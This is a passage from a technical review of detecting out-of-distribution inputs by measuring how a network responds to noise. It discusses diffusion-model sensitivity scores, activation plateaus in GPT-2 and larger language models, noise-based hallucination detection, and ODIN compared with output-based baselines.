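Randomly chosen values probably work well because, on average, only one in twenty is among the 5% with the most effect. Those influential values are a poor choice because changing them pushes the image towards its predicted class, and ID images respond strongly to such a push. Liang and colleagues use this response when they change the whole image in the direction that raises its softmax score. The direction of the change can therefore affect whether a larger response indicates an ID or an OOD image. A push towards the predicted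 class may move ID images more, while a change unrelated to the class, such as random noise, moves OOD images more.

Javid and colleagues also use random changes, but they look at the shape of the response as well as its size. They first add noise to the image, because a diffusion model expects noisy input, and then choose 32 random directions v₁, …, v₃₂ of length 1. For each direction they step forwards and backwards by δ = 0.1 and compute

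rⱼ = [g(x + δvⱼ) − g(x − δvⱼ)] / 2δ

where g(x) is the activation vector at the read-out layer. Each rⱼ estimates how fast the layer changes along vⱼ. The 32 vectors form the rows of a matrix R. The eigenvalues of RRᵀ give the strength of the response along its main directions, and the score is the sum of the three largest.

The variance of noisy outputs measures the total response, which is the sum of all 32 eigenvalues. Two inputs can have the same total but different leading eigenvalues. For example, (4, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both sum to 6, but the largest eigenvalue is twice as high in the first. The effective number of directions, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is 2 for the first and 3 for the second. In the CIFAR-10 network, OOD images had the more concentrated responses. When Javid and colleagues replaced the three largest eigenvalues with the total, the average AUROC of their full detector fell from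 0.897 to 0.862. A detector that injects noise could likewise use the largest eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix instead of their summed variance.

The full detector combines sensitivity with reconstruction error. Sensitivity alone averaged 0.856 over the twelve ID–OOD pairs, and reconstruction error alone averaged 0.704. Sensitivity never clearly reversed the ranking of ID and OOD images, whereas reconstruction error fell as low as 0.122 on one pair. The lowest value for sensitivity was 0.501, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on photographs of celebrities. With 500 ID and 500 OOD images, the standard error at chance is about 0.018, so that result is indistinguishable from chance.

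Detection was consistently weakest with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The full detector's AUROC averaged 0.680 on its three pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.017 over five seeds, against 0.911 for CIFAR-10 and more than 0.99 for the other two ID datasets. Adding reconstruction error barely changed the CIFAR-100 average, which was 0.678 with sensitivity alone, and it lowered AUROC from 0.899 to 0.839 when house numbers were the OOD data.

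A diffusion model learns by removing noise from images, so theory already predicts that training makes familiar inputs more stable. The results might not hold for an ordinary classifier. Regmi's results are more informative on this point, because the standard ResNet-50 trains without dropout or injected noise, and OOD images still moved its activations more than familiar images did.

Javid and colleagues give a small example in which a layer's sensitivity separates ID from OOD inputs but its activations do not. ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 2 and 2.5. The layer maps an ID input x to x and an OOD input x to 2(x − 2). Both sets of activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a detector that reads only the activation does no better than chance. The squared slope, which measures sensitivity, is 1 for every ID input and 4 for every OOD input, so it separates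 them perfectly. The noise must be added before this layer, because noise added later cannot separate inputs with the same activations.

### How the response can fade before the output

For diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Javid and colleagues found the best results at the middle layers of the decoder, the half that rebuilds the image. On CIFAR-100, the output was much weaker. Their layer-by-layer charts plot the full detector, which includes reconstruction error, so it is hard to tell from them how sensitive each layer is. When the CIFAR-100 model is tested on house numbers, reconstruction error alone scores 0.122, which lowers the score of a layer that carries little information. On celebrity photographs it scores 0.697, which raises the score of such a layer.

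Comparisons that leave out reconstruction error give cleaner evidence. In all four pairs that Javid and colleagues plot at one noise level, the average OOD and ID responses were further apart, measured in ID standard deviations, at the best middle layers than at the output. The chosen layer also had a higher AUROC than the output on the house-number and CIFAR pairs. In this setting, the output's response to house numbers was about equal to or lower than its response to ID images.

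To explain how the signal can disappear, they analyze a simple case. ID images lie on two parallel sheets a distance ω apart, and OOD images lie halfway between them. The network receives a noisy image and must estimate the clean one. To do so it computes the probability ρ that the image came from the upper sheet:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−ζU))

Here U is the noisy image's distance from the midplane and ζ is the distance between the sheets, both in units of the noise. The slope of ρ with respect to U is ζρ(1 − ρ), which is greatest at the midplane, where ρ = 0.5. Noisy OOD images fall near the midplane more often than noisy ID images do, so a small change to an OOD image changes ρ more, on average, than the same change to an ID image. Softmax probabilities likewise change fastest when no class is clearly the most probable.

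At the output, the clean image lies a distance ω(ρ − 0.5) from the midplane, so a squared response of ρ is multiplied by ω² there. In one numerical example, ω is 0.5 and the largest squared response of ρ is 1/32. The image can also move along the sheets in eight directions, each with a squared response of 1/50 for both ID and OOD images.

| Read-out point | Squared response across the sheets, at the midplane | Squared response in each direction along them | Sum of the three largest |
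|---|---|---|---|
| Inner layer | 1/32 = 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Output | 1/128 = 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

At the inner layer, the response across the sheets is the largest, so the score rises near the midplane and is higher on average for OOD images. At the output, this response is too small to be among the top three. The score is 0.060 for every image, so AUROC is 0.5.

The example shows only that a signal can fade. If the sheets were more than one unit apart, the output would amplify the response of ρ. A network could also represent ρ on a smaller scale internally, and the inner layer would then lose the signal too. Javid and colleagues therefore say that the comparison depends on how strongly each representation weights the different directions.

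Their second construction reverses the order. If the sheets are far apart, noisy ID images rarely land near the midplane, so a network can make its output flat there with little harm to its training objective. OOD images then produce the smaller response at the output, while ρ still responds more to them inside the network. Their bound on the extra squared error falls from 0.18ω², which is not small, for sheets four noise units apart to 0.002ω² for sheets 20 units apart.

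This analysis does not rule out the last layers as a read-out point in general. BLOOD usually gave its best results at the last map, but it also introduces the change just before that map, so no intermediate layers can weaken the response. The networks' tasks also differ. Training a text classifier changes its last layers most, while the last layers of a diffusion model must turn many kinds of features back into pixels. If a method injects noise early in a classifier and measures the response at the logits, the fading argument is a reason to try a middle read-out layer as well.

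### Choosing a read-out layer from ID data alone

A layer that works for one OOD dataset may fail on another, and in practice nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Javid and colleagues therefore create substitutes from ID images:

1. Set aside 500 ID images, and make copies of each rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flipped upside down.
2. Compute the sensitivity of the originals and the copies at every candidate layer, at five levels of image noise.
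3. For each layer, compute the AUROC for telling the copies from the originals, with high sensitivity as the sign of a copy.
4. Average over the four kinds of copy and the five noise levels, and choose the layer with the highest average.
5. At that layer, keep the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among the original images, relative to its mean.

The last step is needed because a shift in the average score is useful for detection only if it is large compared with the variation among ID images, which can be measured without OOD data. All five candidate noise levels are low or moderate, because heavy noise hides the image and makes the network respond alike to every input.

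The procedure chose middle or early decoder layers. The table compares the procedure's own AUROC with the results on real OOD data. The last two columns are averages over three OOD datasets.

| ID data | Chosen layer | Rotated and flipped copies | Sensitivity alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 × 16, block 1 | 0.87 | 0.883 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 × 16, block 4 | 0.73 | 0.678 | 0.680 |
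| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 × 8, block 1 | 0.69 | 0.876 | 0.995 |
| Celebrities (CelebA) | 8 × 8, block 1 | 0.82 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

Success on the copies does not reliably predict how well the detector will work. House numbers had the lowest AUROC on the copies but did far better than CIFAR-100 on real OOD images. The procedure can still be useful because it only has to rank the layers of one network.

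Its ranking was also sometimes poor. For CIFAR-100 with celebrity photographs, the full detector scored 0.544. Choosing the layer and noise levels with separate celebrity photographs raised this to 0.769, so the network contained useful information that the rotated images did not reveal. Rotation may be a weak test for CIFAR-100 because many of its objects, such as apples and plates, look much the same when rotated.

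Rotated copies are also of little help in detecting inputs that differ from the training data in other ways. For networks that plan movements for simulated robots, Javid and colleagues used different copies, such as trajectories in reverse or with shuffled time steps. The full detector then recognized random movements almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. For a network trained on a mixture of good and bad movements, the detector's AUROCs on medium-quality movements were 0.513 to 0.579. These movements resemble part of the mixture, so it is doubtful whether they should count as OOD.

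*SAFE Sensitivity Aware Features for Out of Distribution Object Detection* (2023) also replaces OOD data with altered ID images, but uses them to train a second, small network to distinguish the internal activations of clean training images from those of adversarially altered ones. The small network takes its input from layers chosen for their sensitivity to such changes. At test time, the unaltered image passes through the main network once, and the small network classifies its activations. SAFE uses sensitivity only to choose the layers and does not measure it for test images.

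The same idea could help choose an injection layer. A researcher could add noise at each layer in turn, measure the logit variance for ordinary and rotated ID images, and keep the layer that best separates them. An AUROC below 0.5 at some layer could mean the score direction is reversed there. Javid and colleagues tested the procedure only for read-out layers, and always with changes to the input, so whether it works for injection layers is unknown.

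### A photograph test with the opposite direction

*how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* changes a photograph slightly, runs it through an image network and uses cosine similarity to compare the activations before and after the change. It treats a small fall in similarity as the sign of an OOD image. The method needs no training data, labels or gradients. It reads the third-last convolutional state. The author maintains that other layers in the middle of a network work as well, but the uneven results of Javid and colleagues make this doubtful.

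The evidence is four images, with no AUROC reported. One commenter found the difference between the first two small and hard to judge from so few images. Even if two of the four were OOD and both scored lower than the other two, a score unrelated to whether an image is OOD would produce that order one time in six. The author reports that another user replicated the method in language models.

The images treated as OOD were photographs that someone had scribbled on in an image editor. The author reasons that they are OOD because the training set contained no scribbled-on photographs. But the correct label for a truck is still "truck" after someone draws lines over it, so this is a covariate shift. Javid and colleagues and Regmi mostly test images of entirely different things, and the two kinds of image could plausibly differ in their sensitivity to noise.

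Cosine similarity could also reverse the order of two images, because it ignores changes in the length of the activation vector and measures sideways movement relative to that length. If a small change moves the vector g sideways by a distance d, the similarity falls by about d² / (2‖g‖²). Suppose one image has activations of length 10 that move sideways by 1, and another has activations of length 20 that move sideways by 1.5. The similarity falls by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0028 for the second, so the first image ranks as more sensitive. The scores of Jelenić and colleagues, Javid and colleagues and Regmi would all rank the second image as more sensitive, because they don't divide by the length of the activations.

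This would reconcile the findings only if scribbles make the activations larger. Thick, high-contrast lines might do so in a convolutional layer, but the post includes no measurement of this. In other experiments, OOD inputs had smaller activations. Regmi's OOD images had smaller peak activations, and in Nguyen and colleagues' dropout experiment, letters had the smaller spread by Euclidean distance but the larger by cosine distance. In those cases, dividing by the length should make OOD inputs look more sensitive.

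Recording the distance the activations move separately from their length would show which one produces the effect. Doing this on a few hundred clean and scribbled-on photographs, plus a standard set of images from new classes, would also show whether the direction of the post's result comes from the metric, the scribbles or chance.

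## Experiments on language models

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps one vector of activations for each token. Every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then from an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately.

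Most researchers who add noise to language models want to understand how the models compute or to catch false answers. Their experiments show where in the network noise has the most effect, but they compare real text with artificial activations, or right answers with wrong ones, rather than familiar text with unfamiliar text.

### Plateaus around real activations

Stefan's post on GPT-2, which later papers cite as Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), looks for signs that a network corrects small disturbances. It uses the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 activations per token. The main test has four steps:

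1. Run the model on ten tokens of web text and record the last token's vector in the residual stream as it enters the second layer.
2. Rotate this vector in a random direction by an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, keeping its length fixed.
3. Run the remaining layers and compute the KL divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the original ones.
4. Do the same from a starting vector that comes from a random number generator instead of a text.

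Rotating real activations barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, while rotating random activations changed it immediately. Stefan calls the flat stretch an activation plateau. The distance between late-layer activations showed the same contrast, so softmax alone does not explain it. A 40-degree rotation moves a vector by 68% of its length, which is much larger than the weak noise for which the Jacobian predicts the response.

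The random vectors have the same mean and covariance as real activations, which makes the comparison fairer. Suppose real activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one coordinate and 1 in another. Random vectors with the same average length but equal variance in both coordinates would have a standard deviation of about 7 in each. Their second coordinate would usually be far outside the normal range, and the model might react oddly to that value alone. Matching the mean and covariance rules this out, though real activations may have other regularities that the random vectors lack.

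Stefan found that perturbing a model's activations in random directions that treat all coordinates alike changed the output much less than perturbing them in directions with the covariance of real activations. Detectors that inject noise normally use the first kind, adding independent noise of equal strength to every activation. Noise with the covariance of real activations might change the output more at the same length, but nobody seems to have tried it in a detector.

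A random activation is also a poor substitute for an OOD text. Even a strange text passes through the model's embeddings and first layer before reaching the second, while a random vector probably matches no text. After only one layer, the vector for an ordinary word in an unfamiliar kind of document may look ordinary. Stefan himself writes that the plateau result may only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

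A commenter named Lawrence gave a simpler explanation than error correction. Small variations in a text rarely change its right continuation, so a model that predicts well must be stable around real examples. Training does not push the model to be stable around activations very far from those it produced in training. This would make the model more sensitive to noise on some OOD texts, provided they produce such activations. Stefan replied that this explains why a model should be stable but not how it achieves stability.

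In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested artificial activations, which are closer to those from an unfamiliar text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to write each real activation vector as a sum of a few features, and built the artificial activations from the features it found. These had weaker plateaus than real activations, although Stefan had expected them to be stable. Activations that combine familiar features in unnatural ways may therefore be more sensitive to noise. However, an OOD text combines features in ways that are possible in language, while the artificial activations might not.

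Stefan's second result was that moving a real activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it in a random direction with realistic covariance. He took this as a sign that the model responds most to directions that carry features. In September 2024 he added that he had become less confident about this. His doubt does not extend to the plateaus. It comes from follow-up work with Lee, which found effects in the random baseline that might explain most of the difference.

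In a reply to the post, Stefan reports that the difference between "real-other" and "random" disappeared when he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd. The post uses these labels for both starting vectors and directions, so he could be referring to either result. The exchange is mainly about why real activations are stable, which suggests that he means the plateaus. Almost none of the network remains after the 12th layer to suppress the noise.

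### More layers, larger models and sharper boundaries

Two later studies moved an activation toward another real activation instead of in a random direction. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, giving A and B. They then replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activations after the last layer moved, as a fraction of how far they moved at t = 1.

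For two prompts that call for different next words, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For prompts that differed only in describing a cloud of "mist" or a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries between them, and that each region holds prompts with similar meanings.

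The researchers measured the sharpness of the jump on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. A steady change has a slope of 1. If the output is flat for the first and last 40% of the path, the slope in between must average 5. The maximum slope rose with model size in both Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and OLMo (1 and 7 billion). It also rose during training, whereas models with random weights gave almost straight lines. They saw similar results in several other families but not in Gemma.

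In a larger model, noise should therefore have little effect on an input deep inside a region and a large effect on one close to a boundary. This difference would help detect unfamiliar texts if they tend to lie near boundaries, but the study did not test any such texts. Its main experiments changed activations only immediately after the first layer, though preliminary tests at later layers suggested the same pattern.

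Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, systematically varied the injection and read-out layers in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They tested no other model, so their results don't show how model size affects the plateaus. The plateaus became flatter and the boundaries sharper as they moved the injection layer earlier or the read-out layer later. When they kept the number of layers in between fixed, injecting at early layers still sharpened the boundaries somewhat more than injecting at late ones.

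To find which part of a layer causes the plateaus, they held the output of every attention block at its average over the whole path. This hardly changed the curve, but doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without layer normalization gave nearly the same curves as the original, so the plateaus do not depend on normalization.

The Jacobians of the MLP blocks had their largest norms at the boundary, and the effect built up from layer to layer. Suppose each layer multiplies a small change by 1.1 at the boundary and by 0.9 on the plateau. The change at the boundary is then about 7 times as large as the one on the plateau after 10 layers, and about 410 times as large after 30. This compounding is a reason to inject noise early and measure its effect late, although doing so requires the most computation.

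Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that boundaries might be places where activations leave the range covered by training data. They cite Novak and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, where softmax may have produced the apparent stability. Their own Jacobians come from inside the network, so softmax cannot affect them. But the points at the boundary are mixtures of two activations, and it is unclear whether any real text would produce such activations.

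### Noise as a detector of false answers

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* reports AUROCs for detecting language models' wrong answers by adding noise to their activations. The method has the same Bayesian rationale as Monte Carlo dropout. Adding a constant vector to the activations of an MLP block is equivalent to changing the block's bias terms, so each noisy run is like running a slightly different model. The Bayesian interpretation is loose, however, because the researchers tune the noise strength instead of deriving it from the training data.

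The method generates ten answers to each question. For each answer, it adds one vector of uniform noise to the MLP activations in the upper layers, using the same vector for every token. The model also samples tokens at a temperature of 0.5, which favors likely tokens more than its original probabilities do. The score is the entropy of the ten final answers. If seven answers are 18 and three are 20, the entropy is 0.61. A question counts as a hallucination when the most common answer is wrong.

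The researchers tested six models on GSM8K, TriviaQA and CSQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). The table gives AUROC in percent, without and with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.36 → 57.11 | 58.97 → 61.71 | 68.65 → 69.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.53 → 82.70 | 70.72 → 72.83 | 77.40 → 78.49 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.86 → 72.51 | 75.05 → 76.60 | 82.00 → 82.02 |
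| Mistral-7B | 75.85 → 78.50 | 76.52 → 79.55 | 75.86 → 77.76 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 71.56 → 76.14 | 70.59 → 71.56 | 74.03 → 75.05 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 77.20 → 79.25 | 67.55 → 69.10 | 73.39 → 75.10 |

Noise raised the average in every case, by 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that the gain is larger when the model reasons through several steps, because the effect of the noise accumulates. The noise did not make the answers worse. Llama-2-7B-chat solved 23.64% of the GSM8K problems without noise and 24.09% with it.

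Because accuracy is this low, the model's answers to more than three quarters of the problems count as hallucinations. These problems are the same kind of school mathematics as the ones it solves, so the score mostly detects ordinary mistakes on a familiar type of question rather than OOD inputs.

Part of the gain could come from extra randomness of any kind. To check this, the researchers raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise. This brought no further improvement, while adding noise at 0.8 did. They also found a correlation of 0.58 between the entropy from noise alone and the entropy from random token choice alone, which they take as evidence that the two measure different kinds of uncertainty. But ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy, so even two sets of ten drawn in the same way would not correlate perfectly. The correlation between two such sets would show how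 much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is sampling error.

On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. For Llama-2-7B-chat, predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the generated tokens and corrects for length, reached 79.28 without noise, compared with 75.05 for answer entropy with noise. Adding noise raised the result for predictive entropy to 79.92 and improved the results for four other scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

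Changing the prompt can also provide some of the benefit of adding noise. Shuffling the example questions in Llama-3.2-3B's prompt raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 77.40 to 78.33, nearly as high as the 78.49 achieved with noise. On GSM8K, shuffling lowered AUROC slightly, to 76.10, so it was not a substitute for noise there.

### Comparing layers and kinds of noise

The same paper compares injection layers on CSQA:

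| Layers with noise | Noise strength α | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.55 |
| Lower (0–10) | 0.01 | 70.03 |
| Middle (10–20) | 0.01 | 69.68 |
| Upper (20–32) | 0.05 | 69.10 |
| All (0–32) | 0.005 | 70.68 |

The order fits the plateau experiments, in which early injection had the strongest effect, but the differences are small. With 1,221 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. Comparisons between rows are more precise because the rows share the same questions, but the 0.9-point gap between the lower and upper layers is still weak evidence. The researchers tuned α separately for the lower, middle and upper layers, so the table compares these groups at their best. Every row with noise covers at least ten layers.

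The baseline of 67.55 also conflicts with the main results, where Llama-2-7B-chat, the model named in the text, has an AUROC of 70.59 without noise. The figures 67.55 and 69.10 match those of Llama-2-13B-chat, which has 40 layers rather than the 32 in this test. If 70.59 is the right baseline, noise in the lower, middle or upper layers made detection worse, and noise in all of them improved it by only 0.09 points. A separate comparison of attention and MLP noise also starts from 67.55, and gives 69.95 for noise in the upper MLP blocks and 69.10 for noise in the attention blocks. The two tables therefore give different results for the upper MLP layers. The ranking of layers is too uncertain to guide the choice of where to inject noise.

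Sharing one noise vector across layers has a clearer advantage over using a separate vector for each layer (82.70 against 80.20 for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K). The residual stream explains this advantage, because it sums the noise from all the layers. If eight layers each add noise with a standard deviation of s, the sum has a standard deviation of 8s when they share a vector, but only √8 × s, or about 2.8s, when their vectors are independent.

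Shared noise is therefore up to 2.8 times as strong as independent noise when it leaves those layers, although α was 0.09 for both. The advantage may come entirely from this extra strength. Repeating the comparison with a larger α for the independent noise would show whether it does.

The exact distribution of the noise seems to matter little. On CSQA with Llama-3.2-3B, noise centered on zero scored 72.27, compared with 72.83 for the usual positive noise and 70.72 for no noise. Gaussian noise within the same limits did about as well as uniform noise. Dropout on 1% of the outputs of the upper MLP blocks lowered accuracy on CSQA from 70.11% to 67.50%, whereas accuracy with additive noise was 70.83%. Many language models are trained without dropout, so they have not adapted to it.

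### Confident errors and noise in the embeddings

Other researchers add the noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. *False Fixed Points* (2025) measures how far this noise moves the final layer's activations for confident wrong answers and confident right ones. The activations moved almost equally far for both groups at eight noise strengths from 0.0025 to 0.05. In two smaller models, the average movement was slightly smaller for confident wrong answers, but within 2–3% of the average for confident right ones.

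The result in *False Fixed Points* may differ from the success of noise on GSM8K because the paper compares answers of similar confidence, while the hallucination tests include every wrong answer, many of them given with low confidence. Noise may mainly help detect errors that the model's own probabilities already reveal. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the injection layer and the read-out point also differ.

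*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) offers more favorable evidence for embedding noise. It describes a method for detecting "stubborn errors" from gradient sensitivity, and argues that a small change to the embeddings is locally equivalent to a small change to the model's weights. Gaussian noise matched or beat dropout in five of six settings. This supports choosing Gaussian noise over dropout, but does not show that the noise provides information beyond the output probabilities.

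*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) scores each token of an answer separately. The method takes a finished answer, adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the answer, and computes how much the probability of each generated token varies. Because the answer already exists, each noise sample requires only one forward pass for all its tokens, which takes much less compute than generating ten new answers.

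A high score can indicate an error, but it can also indicate that a token depends strongly on the text before it, as the result of a calculation does. When the researchers restarted generation at a sensitive token, the reasoning stayed coherent. An OOD detector that averaged such scores might therefore flag a long calculation just because each step depends on the one before.

### Typos, dropout and the layers where they matter

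Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, corrupted the text itself with typos, scanning errors and similar changes. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and computed 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted averages. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, this divergence started large, then shrank by a fifth to three fifths. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew towards the output for nearly every kind of corruption.

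The growth was stronger in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ratio of late to early divergence rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. This seems to contradict the finding that larger models have more distinct plateaus. A possible but untested explanation is that a typo, which can replace one token with several others, carries the activations over a plateau boundary, beyond which later layers enlarge the difference.

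Labiosa and colleagues also compared questions that a model got wrong after the corruption with questions it still got right. In Phi-3.5, the divergence hardly differed between the two groups in layers 0–14 and differed most in layers 28–32, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most corruptions. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.66. The other four models also showed the difference mainly in deep layers. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025), which perturbs the signals that encode each token's position, likewise finds the largest effects in the middle and late layers of Llama-3.2-3B.

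These results concern where to measure a disturbance, but different layers caused the errors. Labiosa and colleagues recovered the most answers in a corrupted run when they restored clean activations at layers 1–8 of Phi-3.5. Layers with greater divergence tended to recover fewer answers, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88 in the two models where this procedure worked reliably. However, neighboring layers are so alike that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent points. A large response at a layer is therefore not evidence that noise should be injected there.

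Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, asked where dropout best imitates real uncertainty. They ran a model with dropout on easy questions and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's last hidden state, to predict whether the answer was right. They then tested the probe on harder questions, running the model without dropout. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on two difficult datasets, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with the probe reading the state before or after the answer.

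| Test | No dropout | Dropout in attention blocks | Dropout in MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, before | 0.550 | 0.592 | 0.449 |
| GPQA, after | 0.685 | 0.624 | 0.590 |
| MMLU-Pro, before | 0.558 | 0.563 | 0.486 |
| MMLU-Pro, after | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.657 |

Dropout in the attention blocks beat dropout in the MLP blocks in all four tests. Hager and colleagues reason that noise closer to the input resembles real uncertainty more, because the rest of the model then processes it normally. But every layer contains both kinds of block, so the tests compare block types rather than early and late layers. In both tests after the answer, the probe trained without dropout ranked answers best. Dropout mainly improved calibration, bringing the probe's probabilities closer to the true rate of correct answers, which does not affect AUROC.

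Models can also respond to the noise itself. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that eight language models could identify which sentence in a prompt had perturbed activations, often with perfect accuracy.

### No AUROC yet for unfamiliar text

Literature searches in December 2026 found no study that adds random noise to a language model's activations and reports an AUROC for detecting OOD text. The closest result is from BLOOD, which computes the sensitivity between neighboring layers of text classifiers without injecting noise.

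GPT-2 would be enough for a first test. An experimenter could add noise at the second layer, as Stefan did, and compare web text with text that is rare on the web. The two sets should have similar next-token entropy, because unfamiliar text is often harder to predict and a flat distribution responds to noise differently from a sharply peaked one. Without this matching, the score could separate the sets by predictability alone. Repeating the test at later layers would show whether the contrast fades, as it did between real and random activations. Larger models are harder to test because their training data are often secret, so text that looks unusual may have been in the training set.

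## Noise sensitivity compared with output-based detectors

Perturbing a network is worthwhile only if it detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the scores from one ordinary forward pass. A fair test uses the same network and inputs for both methods. Few such tests add random noise to a hidden layer. Most change the input image or the weights. The oldest of them, ODIN, changes the image but still computes its score from the softmax output.

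### ODIN and the directed step

Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN in 2017 as an improvement on maximum softmax probability (MSP). It first divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax, so that the probability of class i becomes

Sᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At a high temperature such as 1,000, the exponentials are almost linear, and the largest of N probabilities is close to (1/N)(1 + m/T), where m is the gap between the top logit and the average logit. The score then ranks inputs by m. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (6, 5, 0) have MSPs of 0.936 and 0.730, because the top two logits are closer together in the second input. At T = 1,000 both inputs score 0.3341, because the top logit is 2.33 above the average for both.

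ODIN then changes the image x in the direction that raises its top probability S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S)

ODIN moves each color value up or down by the same small amount ε and runs the network again on the resulting image x̃. A low top probability suggests an OOD image. For a small step, log S rises by about ε‖∇ log S‖₁, where ‖∇ log S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. At high temperature, ODIN therefore ranks images roughly by m + ε‖∇m‖₁. The second term is a kind of sensitivity, and ODIN treats a high value as a sign of an ID image.

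On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as OOD data, FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN, and AUROC rose from 0.953 to 0.991. The gain was smaller with a Wide ResNet, where FPR95 on the same data fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues chose among 210 combinations of T and ε using 1,000 images from that dataset, although they report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered.

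ODIN has done worse on later benchmarks. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results of Zhang and colleagues, which *WeiPer* reprints, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.829 on near-OOD images with ODIN and 0.880 with MSP. On far-OOD images, it reached 0.880 with ODIN and 0.907 with MSP. ODIN was better on handwritten digits (0.952 against 0.926) but much worse on house numbers (0.846 against 0.915). The benchmark changed the network, the OOD data and the tuning procedure together, so it is hard to tell which change removed ODIN's advantage.

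As Regmi's pixel tests suggested, ID images can respond more to a push towards the predicted class even if OOD images respond more to other changes. For example, suppose images have four color values, and the gradient of m is (1, 1, 1, 1) for an ID image and (3, 0, 0, 0) for an OOD image. ODIN's step raises m by 4ε for the ID image but only 3ε for the OOD image. Random noise of standard deviation σ affects the OOD image more, giving m a variance of 9σ², compared with 4σ² for the ID image.

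ODIN also tracks only the confidence in the predicted class, while a noise test usually adds up changes in all the logits or activations. For an ID image, the confidence in its own class could change steeply while the other quantities stay nearly flat. These calculations show that the two findings are compatible, but not that real images follow this pattern. Testing that would require measuring both responses on the same images.

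### Results on the same networks and data

The baseline in each row of the table needs only one clean forward pass. SCALE, the baseline in two rows, multiplies the penultimate activations by a factor that depends on the largest activations' share of the total, then computes an energy score. AdaSCALE adjusts that factor using the network's response to a small change in the image. The text rows are averages over the eight datasets on which Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD. The baseline in those rows is energy because it had the best average of the three output scores.

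| Task | Perturbation | Rival | Rival's AUROC | AUROC with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet crops, DenseNet | directed step (ODIN) | MSP | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD, ResNet-18 | directed step (ODIN) | MSP | 0.880 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD, ResNet-18 | directed step (ODIN) | MSP | 0.907 | 0.880 |
| Texts, RoBERTa | dropout, 30 runs | entropy | 0.793 | 0.800 |
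| Texts, ELECTRA | dropout, 30 runs | entropy | 0.812 | 0.815 |
| Texts, RoBERTa | infinitesimal, last map (BLOOD) | energy | 0.834 | 0.806 |
| Texts, ELECTRA | infinitesimal, last map (BLOOD) | energy | 0.820 | 0.870 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD, ResNet-50 | 5% of color values, response alone | energy | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD, ResNet-50 | 5% of color values, response alone | energy | 0.881 | 0.681 |
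| ImageNet, near-OOD, ResNet-50 | 5% of color values (AdaSCALE) | SCALE | 0.742 | 0.790 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD, ResNet-50 | 5% of color values (AdaSCALE) | SCALE | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD, ResNet-50 | random changes to the last weights | MSP | 0.760 | 0.777 |
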